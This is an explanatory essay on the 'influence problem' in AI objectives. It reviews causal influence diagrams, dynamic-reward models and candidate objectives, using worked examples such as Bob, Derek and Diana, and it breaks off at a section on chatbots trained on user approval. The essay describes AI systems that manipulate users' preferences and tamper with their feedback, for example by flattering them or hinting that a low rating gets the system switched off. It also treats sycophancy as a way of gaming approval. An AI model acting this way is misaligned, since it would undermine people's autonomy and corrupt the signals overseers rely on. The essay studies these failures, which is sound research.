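# The Influence Problem: AI Objectives Defined over a Person's Mental State

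## When an objective depends on what someone thinks or feels

Many AI systems have objectives that depend, directly or indirectly, on a person's state of mind. A video site scores its recommender by clicks, which depend on viewers' tastes. A chatbot company trains its model on people's ratings of its answers, so the raters' preferences and beliefs affect the training. A tutoring program is meant to change what a student understands. Each of these systems can raise its score by changing the person, and that change may be what the person wanted or close to the opposite. The influence problem is how to tell these cases apart well enough to build a system that helps people without reshaping them to raise its score.

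Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error from a numerical score. The system, called an *agent*, takes actions in an environment, and its *policy* is the rule by which it picks an action in each situation. After each action it receives a number, the *reward*, and training adjusts the policy to maximize the expected total reward. The *horizon* is how many future steps count toward that total. With a horizon of one, only the next reward counts, but with a horizon of a thousand, the agent can increase its total by accepting a smaller reward now if that leads to larger rewards later.

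A personal assistant on a phone might ask its user every evening how satisfied she is, on a scale from 1 to 10, and receive her answer as its reward. *REALab* (2020), a paper on systems that interfere with their own feedback, gives a very similar example of an assistant that learns from answers to the question "how satisfied are you with the current situation?" We can call the user Alice, after a character in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), by Carroll, Foote and colleagues. Alice has health problems and asks the assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food.

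### Three ways to a higher rating

The assistant can improve Alice's situation. It finds healthy food she actually enjoys, she starts to feel better, and her 6 becomes an 8.

An assistant can also change the user's standards. In an example from Carroll, Foote and colleagues, the assistant learns during training that soothing Alice's worries about her health satisfies her more than constantly encouraging her to eat well, so it soothes her and supports her unhealthy eating. Alice ends up genuinely satisfied, but she might have found this result horrifying when she made the original request.

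The AI can also distort her report. It might ask for the rating straight after a compliment, or hint that a low number will get it switched off. This changes her answer without changing her health or her standards. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey of the field, uses the term feedback tampering for influence on the users whose answers train the reward. Feedback can also be distorted without pressure. In a post for the Causal Incentives Working Group, Ward, Everitt and colleagues describe someone who approves a credible-sounding summary that misses the key points.

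All of these routes look like the same 8 in the training data. Which one the assistant learns depends partly on the horizon. Soothing Alice out of her worries may take weeks of conversation, and during training an agent can't try out influence that takes more steps than its horizon. A short horizon can therefore prevent slow kinds of influence, but it doesn't prevent compliments, which work in one step, or clickbait, where a misleading headline wins a click today and loses trust later. A longer horizon helps against clickbait because the lost trust eventually affects the reward. Carroll, Foote and colleagues note that this was one of YouTube's motives for exploring longer horizons, and they conclude that no setting of the horizon is guaranteed to remove every incentive to influence people.

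### The state and the number that stands in for it

"Satisfaction" in this example covers two things. One is the *target state*, the mental state that the designers want to improve. The other is the *measure*, the observable signal that stands in for the target state during training. Here the measure is a number from 1 to 10, but elsewhere it might be a click, a survey answer or a test score. Social scientists have long dealt with this gap. *Measurement and Fairness* (2019) describes their usual approach, which is to use a statistical model to link a theory's unobservable constructs to observable data. The link rests on assumptions, and where those fail, training that strongly optimizes the measure can raise it without improving the target state.

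Medicine has a well-studied example that doesn't involve AI. Patients with a life-threatening disease sometimes report a stable or even improving quality of life. In *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes*, Vanier, Oort and colleagues (2021) use the term "response shift" for cases where a change in what is being measured does not fully explain the change in the score. Suppose a person rates chronic back pain at 5 out of 10, where 10 is the worst pain imaginable. They then have an agonizing attack of renal colic, and afterwards they rate the same back pain at 3. Both answers are honest, but the person now imagines a worse pain at the top of the scale.

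So "changing someone's standards" can mean two different things. In the back-pain case, the number changed but the pain didn't, so the measure no longer tracked the target. In Alice's case, the number rose because her satisfaction rose. If satisfaction is the target, the measure is working as intended, and using a better questionnaire wouldn't reveal a problem. Anyone who objects to what the assistant did has to argue that satisfaction was the wrong target or that Alice became satisfied in the wrong way.

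Asking people about a preference also influences it. Kanwal and Tran (2026) reach this conclusion in *Constructive Alignment* after reviewing a large body of research on how people form preferences. In one classic experiment, people favoured a medical treatment more when the description gave survival rates than when it gave mortality rates, though the probabilities were identical. An assistant that words its own evening question therefore has some control over the answer.

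### Means, judge or goal

A mental state can play different roles in an objective, and the right remedy for unwanted influence depends on the role.

Sometimes a person's mental state is only a *means to reward*. For example, the designers of a recommender may reward clicks without mentioning taste. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) points out that users with predictable tastes are easier to serve, so the system can do well by making its users more predictable instead of catering to the tastes they have. The designers never wanted to change anyone's tastes, so they can try to remove that route from the objective and keep the rest. Path-specific objectives are meant to do this by counting an action's effects on reward only along chosen causal routes.

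In other cases, the person's mental state is the *judge of outcomes*. The objective scores outcomes by the person's current preferences, so an agent that shifts those preferences shifts the score of everything else. Early Alice and late Alice disagree about the fast food, so the remedy involves choosing whose evaluation counts or how to combine them. To study that choice, Carroll, Foote and colleagues built a dynamic-reward model, a decision model in which a person's evaluation of outcomes can change, including through the AI's actions.

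Sometimes the objective is to improve a person's mental state, such as their wellbeing or understanding, so the system has to influence it. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) mentions systems that choose the order of maths exercises so that students learn more. Such a system is designed to have an incentive to change students' beliefs, and it would be useless if it didn't act on that incentive. Its designer therefore can't just block its influence on students' minds, and has to separate good ways of changing them from bad ones. That is harder, because both act on the same beliefs and may lead to the same test score.

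The roles can overlap. Alice's satisfaction is the measure of the assistant's work, and it is also the goal if the company's aim is to satisfy her.

### Drawing the routes

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, analyse these situations with *causal influence diagrams*. A diagram of this kind consists of nodes and arrows, with no loops, and an arrow from one node to another means that the first affects the second. A decision node, often a square, is where the agent chooses, and the arrows into it come from whatever the agent can observe at that moment. A utility node, often a diamond, is what the agent maximises, and no arrow leaves it. Everything else is a chance node. (That name appears in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), among other places; Everitt and colleagues call them structure nodes.)

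In a rough version of their recommender diagram, a square on the left represents the posts that the system shows. One arrow runs from the square across to a diamond, the user's clicks, because some posts attract more clicks than others. Another runs from the square up to a circle, the user's opinions after reading, and a third runs from the circle down to the diamond. The posts therefore affect clicks both directly and through the user's opinions.

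An agent has an *instrumental control incentive* on a variable when it gains reward by way of its effect on that variable. The exact definition uses a hypothetical. Keep the agent's best decision as it is, but give the variable X the value it would have had under some other decision, d. If the expected utility changes, and does so for every optimal policy, the incentive is there:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\,U_{X_d} \mid \mathrm{pa}^D\,] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\,U \mid \mathrm{pa}^D\,]$$

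Here π* is an optimal policy, U is utility, and pa^D is what the agent observes when it decides. The subscripted U is utility in the hypothetical, where only X behaves as if the agent had chosen d.

In an invented example, political posts leave a user agitated and apolitical posts leave them calm. An agitated user gives political posts 6 clicks, while a calm user gives political posts 4 clicks and apolitical posts 5. The best policy is to show political posts, which get 6 clicks. If the user saw those posts but was in the calm state that apolitical posts would have produced, clicks would fall to 4. Because changing the user's state of mind in this way changes the number of clicks, there is an instrumental control incentive on that state. The effect on the user's state also determines the best policy here, since apolitical posts would win by 5 clicks to 4 if the user stayed calm whatever they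 read.

Real systems seldom come with such numbers, but the diagram alone can show whether an incentive is possible. Everitt and colleagues proved that a diagram with a single decision admits an instrumental control incentive on X exactly when a directed path runs from the decision through X to a utility node, D → X → U. Both parts of the path are needed because the agent can't change X without a path from the decision to X, and changing X doesn't affect the utility without a path from X to the utility. "Admits" means that some set of numbers compatible with the diagram produces the incentive, though the system's actual numbers may not.

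An agent has an incentive to control a variable, in this sense, only if its decision can affect the variable and the variable can affect its objective. In *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) give the example of a lecturer who cares about students' test results and is deciding whether to put a lecture online. The lecturer has an incentive to control attendance because the decision affects attendance, which in turn affects the results. Student illness also affects attendance, and the lecturer would control it if they could, but the decision doesn't affect illness, so it doesn't meet the first condition.

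In a diagram of Alice's assistant, her health, her standards and her mood when she answers each have a circle, with an arrow from the assistant's decision and an arrow to the rating. All three meet the criterion, including her health, which is the one everybody wants the assistant to affect. The criterion identifies ways the assistant could raise its rating by influencing Alice, but a person has to decide which of them are welcome.

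For the recommender, Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding the system for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's preferences, instead of for real clicks. Changes in the user's opinions then no longer affect the reward, but the system still gains by choosing posts the user would like. This requires the model to predict what the user would have clicked before the system's posts changed their opinions. If the model's training data reflects those changes, they affect the reward again.

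The method is also limited because somebody must know the causal structure, and the graph doesn't rank incentives by strength. Carroll, Chan and colleagues raise a further difficulty with minds, which is that the boundary between a person's preferences and beliefs is unclear, so it's unclear which circles to draw.

### Influence compared with what?

Another approach is to examine where the person ends up, rather than the routes to reward. People change all the time, so the outcome has to be compared with a *baseline*, which is how the person's mental state would have developed under some reference policy. Carroll, Foote and colleagues use a policy of doing nothing at every step. By their definition, an objective creates an *influence incentive* when every policy that is optimal for it leads to a different course of mental states than doing nothing would.

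The influence incentive also covers side effects, which the instrumental control incentive leaves out. Their example is an objective that rewards an agent only for acting as randomly as possible. The person's mental state has no effect on that reward. But if random behaviour happens to push people's preferences off their usual course, every optimal policy does so, and the influence incentive is present. A more everyday example might be a news app that its makers reward only for loading quickly. If short, angry items load fastest, readers get angrier, even though their anger doesn't increase the app's reward.

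How much this matters depends on whether accidental influence is mostly harmless. Carroll, Foote and colleagues doubt that we can count on that, so they chose their broader notion. But it still leaves out some cases where there is an instrumental control incentive. Suppose a system gets the most clicks by leaving a user alone, because any message would annoy her. The system can affect its reward through her mood, so there is an instrumental control incentive, yet her mind develops just as it would have without the system.

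Choosing the baseline takes some judgement. A person's starting state won't work, since people change without any interference, and a good news recommender should change what its readers believe. It is also unclear what "doing nothing" means for a recommender. Carroll, Chan and colleagues list random posts, newest posts first, a competitor's recommender and no platform at all as possibilities. Someone whose politics have moved left over a year of scrolling may count as heavily influenced under one of these baselines and hardly influenced under another.

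### When influence is manipulation

None of this makes influence wrong. Carroll, Chan and colleagues reviewed existing accounts of manipulation and sorted their elements along four axes: incentive, intent, covertness and harm.

An incentive, in their sense, exists when changing the person raises the system's reward in training. An incentive isn't sufficient for manipulation, because a system may lack the data or capacity to act on it. Nor is it necessary, since an untrained system could behave manipulatively by chance. Requiring intent is meant to exclude such chance cases. They attribute intent to a system when it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective, which doesn't imply that it is conscious. There is no agreed way to measure intent. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) gives a formal account of intention, which differs from the instrumental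 control incentive but has the same graphical criteria. Under these criteria, an agent can't intentionally bring about an outcome if the graph has no path to it from the agent's decision.

Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. If they know about the influence, it is persuasion when they meaningfully assent to it and coercion when they don't. Surveys are a poor test of awareness, because people can be mistaken about how a system works, and the question itself may lead them to say yes. A new default on organ donor forms can greatly increase registrations by exploiting inertia. One might call that beneficial manipulation, or say that it still does harm by bypassing people's deliberation.

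Some researchers avoid the argument about harm by counting all intentional influence as manipulation. By that definition, the maths tutor is manipulating the student even if the student signed up for the lessons, knows what they are for and learns the maths. Researchers also differ on how manipulation relates to persuasion. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) treats manipulation as persuasion that deliberately subverts honesty, transparency and autonomy, while Carroll, Chan and colleagues treat the two as separate. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the distinction between manipulation and rational persuasion is contentious in practice.

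Alice's assistant is hard to classify. Its reward clearly gives it an incentive to calm her down. Whether it intends to do so depends on what goes on inside the model, and a simple system could have come to soothe her without anything resembling a plan. The influence is covert unless somebody told her that the assistant gets its reward of 8 by calming her down. Whether she was harmed depends on whether we go by her view when she wanted help or her view afterwards, when she was content with the takeaway.

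## An assistant that can change the preferences it serves

Alice's view of what her assistant should have done is different before and after the soothing. An ordinary reinforcement-learning problem can't represent that difference because it has a single, fixed reward function. Carroll and colleagues, who give the example of Alice, replace it with a family of reward functions, one for each state of mind the person could come to have.

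### The dynamic-reward model

The ordinary problem is a *Markov decision process*, or MDP. It consists of the situations the world can be in, the actions open to the agent, a rule for how actions change the situation, and a reward function. The dynamic-reward version, or DR-MDP, is a tuple with five parts:

$$M=\langle S,\ \Theta,\ A,\ T,\ R_\theta\rangle$$

S is the set of situations in the outside world, A is the set of actions, and Θ is the set of the person's possible cognitive states. For each θ in Θ, the reward function R_θ(s, a, s′) is the score the person would give, while in state θ, to an action a that turns situation s into situation s′. The transition function T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) gives the joint probability of the next situation s′ and the next cognitive state θ′. The model represents influence through this function, since an action can change the person as well as the world.

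The cognitive state covers anything that affects how the person scores an action, including beliefs, moods and hunger. Carroll and colleagues are sympathetic to the objection that a man who turns down breakfast because he has just eaten hasn't changed his preferences. But they define a person's reward function as whatever the best available learning method would produce if run on the person at that moment, because current methods for learning what people want can't cleanly separate a preference from a passing appetite or a false belief.

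A policy is optimal with respect to θ if it earns the highest expected total when R_θ scores every step, even the steps at which the person has moved on to some other state of mind. A DR-MDP is *normatively ambiguous* when no single policy is optimal with respect to every state of mind the person could reach:

$$\nexists\,\pi\ \text{ such that }\ \forall\theta\in\Theta:\quad \pi\in\arg\max_{\pi'}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}R_\theta(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\Big]$$

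Here H is the horizon. To train a system in such a case, its designers have to choose whose scores count. They do this by choosing a further rule, U(ξ), that gives a single score to a whole trajectory ξ, the record of every situation, state of mind and action in a run.

Designers who treat the person's mind as one more part of the state of the world still have to choose U. Carroll and colleagues prove that any DR-MDP can be rewritten as an ordinary MDP by storing the full history in the state. But designers have to pick U before they can do this, so the conversion doesn't help them choose it.

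### Bob and the conspiracy theories

At every step, an AI system can either show Bob conspiracy theories, which makes him a believer, or do nothing, which returns him to his natural state. In his natural state, Bob never wants to see conspiracy theories, even if he were to become a believer. Once he believes them, he always wants to see them, even if he were to stop believing.

| Who gives the score | The AI does nothing | The AI shows conspiracy theories |
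|---|---|---|
| The natural Bob | +10 | −100 |
| Bob the believer | −100 | +100 |

(The scores for doing nothing come from a companion example with the same mathematics.) The best policy under the natural Bob's scores is to do nothing at every step, while the best under the believer's is to show the theories at every step. No policy is best under both, so the case is normatively ambiguous.

Suppose Bob scores each step by the preferences he has at that moment. He doesn't want the first conspiracy theory, so showing it scores −100, but it also makes him a believer, so each later one scores +100. Over H steps, showing him a theory every time scores 100H − 200 in total, while doing nothing scores 10H. Doing nothing is better over two steps, with 20 against 0, but showing the theories is better over three, with 100 against 30, and the gap grows by 90 with each further step. For any horizon of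 three or more steps, the best policy therefore turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist against his initial wishes.

Carroll and colleagues call this objective *real-time reward*. They argue that recommenders trained by reinforcement learning come close to optimizing it, because their reward is usually engagement, and a click reflects what the user likes when they click.

### Holding on to the first preferences

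If the system can gain by changing the preferences used to score it, one could try choosing those preferences in advance. The *initial-reward* objective scores every step according to Bob's state of mind at the start. This protects the natural Bob, because the best policy is now to leave him alone.

But suppose Bob is already a believer when the system learns his preferences. The best policy is then to show him conspiracy theories indefinitely. If he stops believing, the system restores his belief, whatever he now wants. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*. Relearning his preferences every few months might not help, because if the system has kept him believing, he may ask for more of the same. They also imagine a therapy chatbot that learns a user's preferences while he endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. It would keep encouraging those patterns even if he would have come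 to question them on his own.

Evaluating the assistant by one fixed set of preferences doesn't guarantee that the person will keep those preferences. Carroll and colleagues adapted an example of a reluctant poet from the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In their version, a man named Derek has one great ambition, to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. Once he was living as a poet, he would dislike the life.

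Under Derek's initial scores, being a poet is the best outcome, so the best policy gets him writing and keeps him writing. In the process, it replaces the ambition that justified the plan with an aversion. As a poet, he scores each step at −10 for as long as the run lasts. However low these later scores are, the best policy stays the same, because the total doesn't include them.

Carroll and colleagues mark this result as undesirable but allow that readers may disagree. Some will, because Derek knew that poetry might make him unhappy and wanted it anyway, and a friend who pushed him to write might be a good friend. Even so, the example shows that the situation that ranks highest by someone's present preferences may be reachable only if those preferences change, so ignoring preference change doesn't prevent it.

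### Eight candidate objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, two of which are their own. In the table, r_θ(t) is the score that the person in state θ gives to step t, θ_t is the person's actual state at step t, and π_noop is the policy of always doing nothing. Each entry is either a formula whose expected value the system maximises or a description of a condition.

| Objective | Formula | Motive | Failure |
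|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | $\sum_t r_{\theta_t}(t)$ | Whoever lives through a moment should judge it | Pays for moving people into states that give high scores, as with Bob |
| Final | $\sum_t r_{\theta_H}(t)$ | People often judge best in retrospect | Rewards winning over the last judge; converts Bob even at a horizon of one |
| Initial | $\sum_t r_{\theta_0}(t)$ | Changing the person shouldn't change the score | Lock-in for a Bob who starts as a believer; endless unwanted poetry for Derek |
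| Natural-shifts | $\sum_t\sum_\theta \mathbb{P}(\theta_t=\theta\mid\pi_{\text{noop}})\,r_\theta(t)$ | People develop without the AI, so the scores should develop too | Still pushes Derek into poetry; gives up on helping people improve on their usual course |
| Constrained real-time | $\sum_t r_{\theta_t}(t)$, allowing only policies under which θ develops as it would under π_noop | Without influence, real-time scores are safe to use | Rules out welcome influence too, and often leaves only inaction |
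| Myopic | $r_{\theta_t}(t)$, for the current step alone | A system that ignores the future can't plan to change it | Permits one-step influence such as clickbait, and makes the system less capable |
| Privileged | $\sum_t r_{\theta^*}(t)$ for one chosen θ* | Some states of mind are better judges than others | Somebody has to choose θ*, and the best policy may still lead the person away from it |
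| Pareto-efficient unambiguous desirability (ParetoUD) | Every θ rates the policy at least as high as π_noop, and no other such policy is better for one θ and worse for none | Nobody should be worse off, by any of their own standards, because the AI exists | Often leaves only inaction |

Under final reward, the best policy is oddly to keep Derek writing poetry until the last step and then let him stop. Once he stops, he admires poets again, so he looks back and scores the whole miserable period highly.

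Existing training methods resemble several of these objectives. Training a chatbot on raters' comparisons of answers they have already read is close to final reward. It gives the chatbot an incentive to win the rater over, which is one way to explain why some chatbots flatter. Methods that infer preferences from a person's demonstrations and then optimise them are closer to initial reward. These comparisons depend on generous assumptions, such as that the system can infer a person's state of mind from the interaction and that different people's minds change in the same ways. Without those assumptions, the training signal mixes scores from many people in different states of mind, and it seems unlikely to strike the right balance between them.

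ParetoUD needs a little more explanation. Let EU_θ(π) be the expected total when R_θ scores every step under policy π. A policy is *unambiguously desirable* if

$$EU_\theta(\pi)\ \ge\ EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}})\quad\text{for every }\theta\in\Theta$$

The idea comes from a condition in game theory that nobody in a deal should prefer to leave it. Doing nothing always passes this test, since it ties with itself. Pareto efficiency then rules out any passing policy if another passing policy scores higher for at least one self and lower for none. ParetoUD accounts for every self without adding their scores together, so the scores don't have to be on the same scale.

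For example, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher, and an AI could persuade Taylor of either. The future cook and the future teacher disagree about which career is best, but every version of Taylor thinks staying undecided is worst. ParetoUD therefore allows the AI to persuade Taylor of either career, but doesn't allow it to do nothing.

Inaction doesn't satisfy ParetoUD in Taylor's case, because it isn't efficient there, even though it passes the comparison with itself. Kanwal and Tran therefore overstate the problem when they say that inaction always satisfies ParetoUD and conclude that the criterion is trivial. Their prediction that the criterion would often recommend inaction is more plausible in real settings, where a person's possible selves rarely agree as neatly as Taylor's do.

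### How far ahead the system plans

The horizon limits which kinds of influence the system can discover in training. It also determines whether the gains from influence outweigh the losses, and whether the system's total includes the harm that comes later.

Influence has a cost because time spent on changing someone is time not spent on pleasing them as they are. In Bob's case the total cost is 200 points and each step then brings a gain of 90, so influence pays once the horizon exceeds 200/90, or about 2.2. Carroll and colleagues generalise this in a theorem about a simple class of DR-MDPs. The model must be finite and deterministic, and the person must have only two possible reward functions, an original θ₀ and an influenced θ₁. The only way to θ₁ is a particular influence action in a situation that the agent can reach, and there is no way back. Let r̄(π, s, θ) be the long-run average real-time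 reward per step under policy π, starting from situation s and state of mind θ. Let s₀ be the starting situation, s₁ the situation just after the influence action, and Π₀ the set of policies that never influence the person. Suppose that for some policy π and some positive ε,

$$\bar r(\pi,s_1,\theta_1)\;-\;\max_{\pi_0\in\Pi_0}\bar r(\pi_0,s_0,\theta_0)\;>\;\epsilon$$

Then real-time reward creates an influence incentive at every sufficiently long horizon.

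The proof follows the same reasoning as the calculation for Bob. Reaching the influence action takes a fixed number of steps, so the reward lost in getting there is fixed, while the advantage of having influenced the person grows with the horizon and eventually exceeds that loss. The theorem doesn't cover Bob's own case, because doing nothing returns him to his natural state. It also applies only to real-time reward, and its condition is sufficient but not necessary, so influence can increase total reward in other cases too.

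Short horizons can also leave users worse off, as clickbait shows. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a trusting user scores a clickbait item 8 and an honest news item 5. After clickbait, the user is disillusioned and scores news at 1, until a step of news restores their trust. A system with a horizon of one shows clickbait to every trusting user. Its scores alternate between 8 and 1, averaging 4.5 a step, while steady news would average 5. A system that plans further ahead shows news except at the last step of the run, when there is no later loss to take into account. Carroll and colleagues find the same exception in their version.

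The longer horizon helps here only because the disillusioned user's scores count. Under initial reward, the trusting user scores every step, even after the actual user has lost all trust. Clickbait is then worth 8 each time, so the best policy at any horizon is to show only clickbait.

Changing the horizon can also replace one problem with another. A recommender that plans further ahead may give up clickbait but learn to get people addicted. The incentive for a given kind of influence also doesn't grow steadily with the horizon. In one constructed example, influence takes two steps, each with a reward of -10. The reward is then 9 and falls by one at each further step, while leaving the person alone gives a reward of 1 every time. Influence is impossible at a horizon of 1 and worse than leaving the person alone from 2 to 5. It is the best policy from 6 to 15, then worse again from 16 on. In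 another example, influence is the best policy at every odd horizon but no even one. Carroll and colleagues expect real cases to be less erratic, but a designer who tests two horizons and finds no problem can't assume that the ones in between are safe.

It can also be hard to tell what a system's horizon is. In 2016 YouTube chose videos by predicting how much the user would watch over the whole session. The system chose one video at a time without planning later choices, but its predictions already reflected what would happen later. If a company keeps deploying such a system and retraining the predictor on the results, and the predictions are accurate enough, it is in effect using a standard method for solving the long-horizon problem. Carroll and colleagues add that real platforms are messier. Still, a company could believe that its recommender is short-sighted when its effective horizon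 is as long as the longest period its metrics cover.

### Adding up the scores of different selves

A defender of real-time reward might say Bob's case is a bad example, because if the numbers are right, Bob gets far more out of life as a conspiracy theorist, and it's unclear who would have grounds to complain.

Carroll and colleagues reply that the defence needs two contested assumptions: that wellbeing over a life is the sum of wellbeing at each moment, and that a point awarded by one Bob is worth the same as a point awarded by the other. They accept sums for their analysis but doubt that anyone could establish a common scale. Asking Bob how strongly he objects wouldn't settle it. If the natural Bob knew that the believer's scores would outweigh his, he could raise his objection from −100 to −10,000, and the believer could then raise his own scores in response.

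Carroll and colleagues also construct a case in which maximizing total reward goes against what the person prefers in either state of mind. In their original state, the person scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0. Once influenced, they score inaction at 25 and influence at 20. They prefer the AI to do nothing in both states, but because the influenced person gives both options higher scores, the best policy under real-time reward is to influence them at every step except the last. Carroll and colleagues think a system should respect the verdict of someone's possible selves when they all agree. One could still insist that the person is happier when influenced, but it's hard to see why a total of the person's scores should override a preference they hold in both states.

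Stuart Armstrong's post *Heroin model* describes a related problem. In it, an AI treats human preferences as a historical fact that it should learn about but never alter. The AI can force heroin on a human or refrain, and it assumes that the human acts rationally. In reality, a human who gets the drug will desperately seek more, and one who doesn't will make moderate efforts to avoid it.

The AI considers many preferences the human might have, from a strong liking for heroin to a strong dislike. Some are conditional, such as strongly wanting heroin if the AI forces it on them and otherwise mildly wanting to avoid it. At first the AI favours simple hypotheses and has a vague idea that people think heroin is bad, so it refrains. Then it learns exactly how humans behave, and only that conditional preference fits. Forcing the drug would now satisfy a stronger desire than refraining would, so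 the AI forces it.

The AI now knows more about human behaviour but acts worse. Further observation can't correct this, because any behaviour is consistent with perfect rationality if the human's conditional preferences are complicated enough. The fault is in the AI's assumption about how behaviour relates to preference. On Armstrong's account, the injection overwrites what the human really wanted, so the craving that follows isn't evidence of what they wanted before.

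A commenter on the post replied that the AI's behaviour doesn't follow from the model. The human never chooses whether the AI injects the heroin, so the AI can't tell from the human's behaviour whether they value life with heroin at some amount or at 1,000 points less. Both preferences predict the same craving after the injection, so whether the AI injects depends on which one it happened to consider more likely. Armstrong accepted that comparing preferences requires a common scale, and explained that the example had started with the AI inferring the size of a reward from how hard people pursue it. The commenter asked why craving should show that having heroin is very good rather than that going without it is very bad.

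Armstrong and the commenter also disagreed about whether addicting someone to heroin makes their preferences easier to satisfy. The commenter pointed out that an addict might demand twice as much heroin as the AI can supply. Armstrong thought that replacing someone's hopes for art and meaning with a single desire for a drug did make the person easier to satisfy.

As a remedy, the commenter proposed watching whether people try to cause or prevent the event their preferences depend on. If they do neither, the AI should value the event happening and not happening equally, so it would gain nothing by causing or preventing the event itself. This is sensible for events that people can affect, but if someone has no chance to resist an injection, it would leave the AI indifferent about giving one.

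The commenter has the stronger technical argument, and it narrows what the example establishes. Such an AI would not necessarily inject anyone. But whether it does depends on how life with the drug compares with life without it, which we can't determine from the human's behaviour. The same problem applies to Bob's −100 and +100.

### Bad influence or inaction?

Carroll and colleagues conclude that each of the eight objectives either risks undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. Their evidence is a few small examples, for which they worked out the best policies and marked each policy as desirable, undesirable or hard to assess. The examples show that each objective can fail, but not how often it would fail with real people. No objective fails in every example. Real-time reward does badly with Bob, but it leaves Derek alone and mostly avoids clickbait.

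The argument for a deeper problem uses the example of Diana, who is tired and scrolling through bad news on the couch. An AI trainer can nudge her to work out. She doesn't want nudges while she is tired, but once energised she does, even for times when she is tired and won't want them. Her case and Bob's are identical in the model, including the scores. Many people would welcome the nudge and condemn the conversion of Bob, but a formula that takes only the model as its input has to treat the two alike.

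One objection is that the model leaves out what distinguishes the two cases, perhaps that Bob ends up with false beliefs and Diana doesn't. Carroll and colleagues accept that the description is incomplete, but reply that nobody can expect to write down everything morally relevant in advance. Their argument is therefore strongest against an all-purpose formula, such as one for a social media feed that affects people's hobbies, travel plans and politics. But a company that builds only a fitness coach can evaluate the coach by the energised Diana's preferences and defend that choice in public.

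Carroll and colleagues mark constrained real-time reward, one of the cautious objectives, as acceptable or roughly acceptable in all five of the examples they tabulate. It gets these marks because the system does nothing each time, if the default of honest news counts as doing nothing in the clickbait example. This means Diana never gets her nudge, and a tutor under the same constraint could teach students only what they would have learned without a tutor.

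ParetoUD is less passive, but it can select a worrying policy. Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two, and he scores this life at −1. An AI can make him more anxious about dehydration, so that he aims for three units and drinks two. The anxious Charlie scores his new life at −5. ParetoUD still selects this policy because every version of Charlie prefers drinking two units to drinking one. Each version makes that comparison with his own level of worry held constant, so the extra worry never counts against the policy. Carroll and colleagues mark the result as hard to assess. They also describe unambiguous desirability as guaranteeing no harm to any self, but Charlie's case suggests that a person can be harmed by changing from one self to another.

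### What the model leaves out

Charlie's problem is related to a limitation that Carroll and colleagues acknowledge. Their reward functions score what the AI does in the world and have no separate term for changes in a person's state of mind. But people have preferences about how they are changed. Someone may be glad to have their politics altered by a good argument and furious to have them altered by a feed, even if they end up with the same opinions.

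Kanwal and Tran try to fill this gap by treating such *meta-preferences* as limits on which policies the system may use at all. They also separate a person's beliefs from their preferences, which would let a designer tell Bob's case from Diana's. Their first limit concerns conflict between the layers of what a person wants: short-term urges, practical goals, identity and values. If D measures how strongly the layers disagree at a given moment, a policy is admissible only if

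$$\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^t D(\theta_t,s_t)\ \le\ \varepsilon$$

where s_t now includes the person's beliefs, γ is a discount on later conflict and ε is the amount of conflict the designers will tolerate. This would count against an assistant that fed someone's urges at the expense of their values. It wouldn't protect Bob by itself, since a committed conspiracy theorist may have no inner conflict at all. Kanwal and Tran also want changes to be ones that people endorse on reflection and that rest on good evidence, and these conditions fit Bob better. But they offer a sketch, and somebody still has to define D and choose ε, so part of the choice of whose preferences count has moved into the constraints.

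The model also needs a "do nothing" action. In the clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues treat honest news as the default and call the choice somewhat arbitrary. But if clickbait were the default, the trusting user would rate a switch to news as a loss, and ParetoUD would keep the clickbait.

They also assume that the designers know every reward function a person could come to have and how each action moves the person between them. They rightly argue that this strengthens their conclusion, because the difficulties remain even with perfect knowledge. But anyone who wants to use the model has to get that knowledge, and *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) suggests how hard this is. It found that people's moral preferences shifted between sessions, and that some participants relied on fewer of the features they were shown over time. Their choices alone don't reveal why. They may have stopped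 weighing all the information, in which case an AI should follow their earlier choices, or they may have worked out what mattered to them, in which case it should follow the later ones.

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) take a more radical view. They argue that once preferences change, it's unclear what it means to align an AI with them, and that a general-purpose assistant should instead follow the standards of a good assistant, which the people affected would negotiate and agree on. Doctors and teachers work in a similar way. They change people without a theory of which self's preferences should count, and rely on professional norms about what is acceptable. The standards for an assistant would still have to cover Bob and Diana, but they could treat the two differently without deriving the difference from a formula.

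Other recent work considers many people instead of one. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) studies how the strength of alignment interacts with a changing environment, the shape of social networks and differences between people. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) proposes that something like what happened to Bob the believer could happen to a whole population. Language models learn people's beliefs from data, repeat them with added confidence, and then learn from what people write next. The paper models this loop formally and develops the hypothesis that it could leave the population with false beliefs that contrary evidence would hardly change.

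## Chatbots trained on their users' approval

Bob, Derek and Diana are invented, and Carroll and colleagues worked out in theory what the best policy would do to them. A system trained in practice might never find such a policy. Chatbots are a good place to check because approval is part of their training. In the standard method, *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a *reward model* learns to predict which answer people prefer, and the chatbot trains on the reward model's scores. These people are usually paid raters, but developers can also use customers' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which are free.

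*Sycophancy*, a well-known problem with chatbots, means agreeing with, flattering or validating users too much. If training on approval makes a chatbot more sycophantic, the chatbot is exploiting approval as a measure. That alone doesn't show that the flattery changes users, or that they approve of answers that leave them worse off.

### Simulated users with a thumbs-up button

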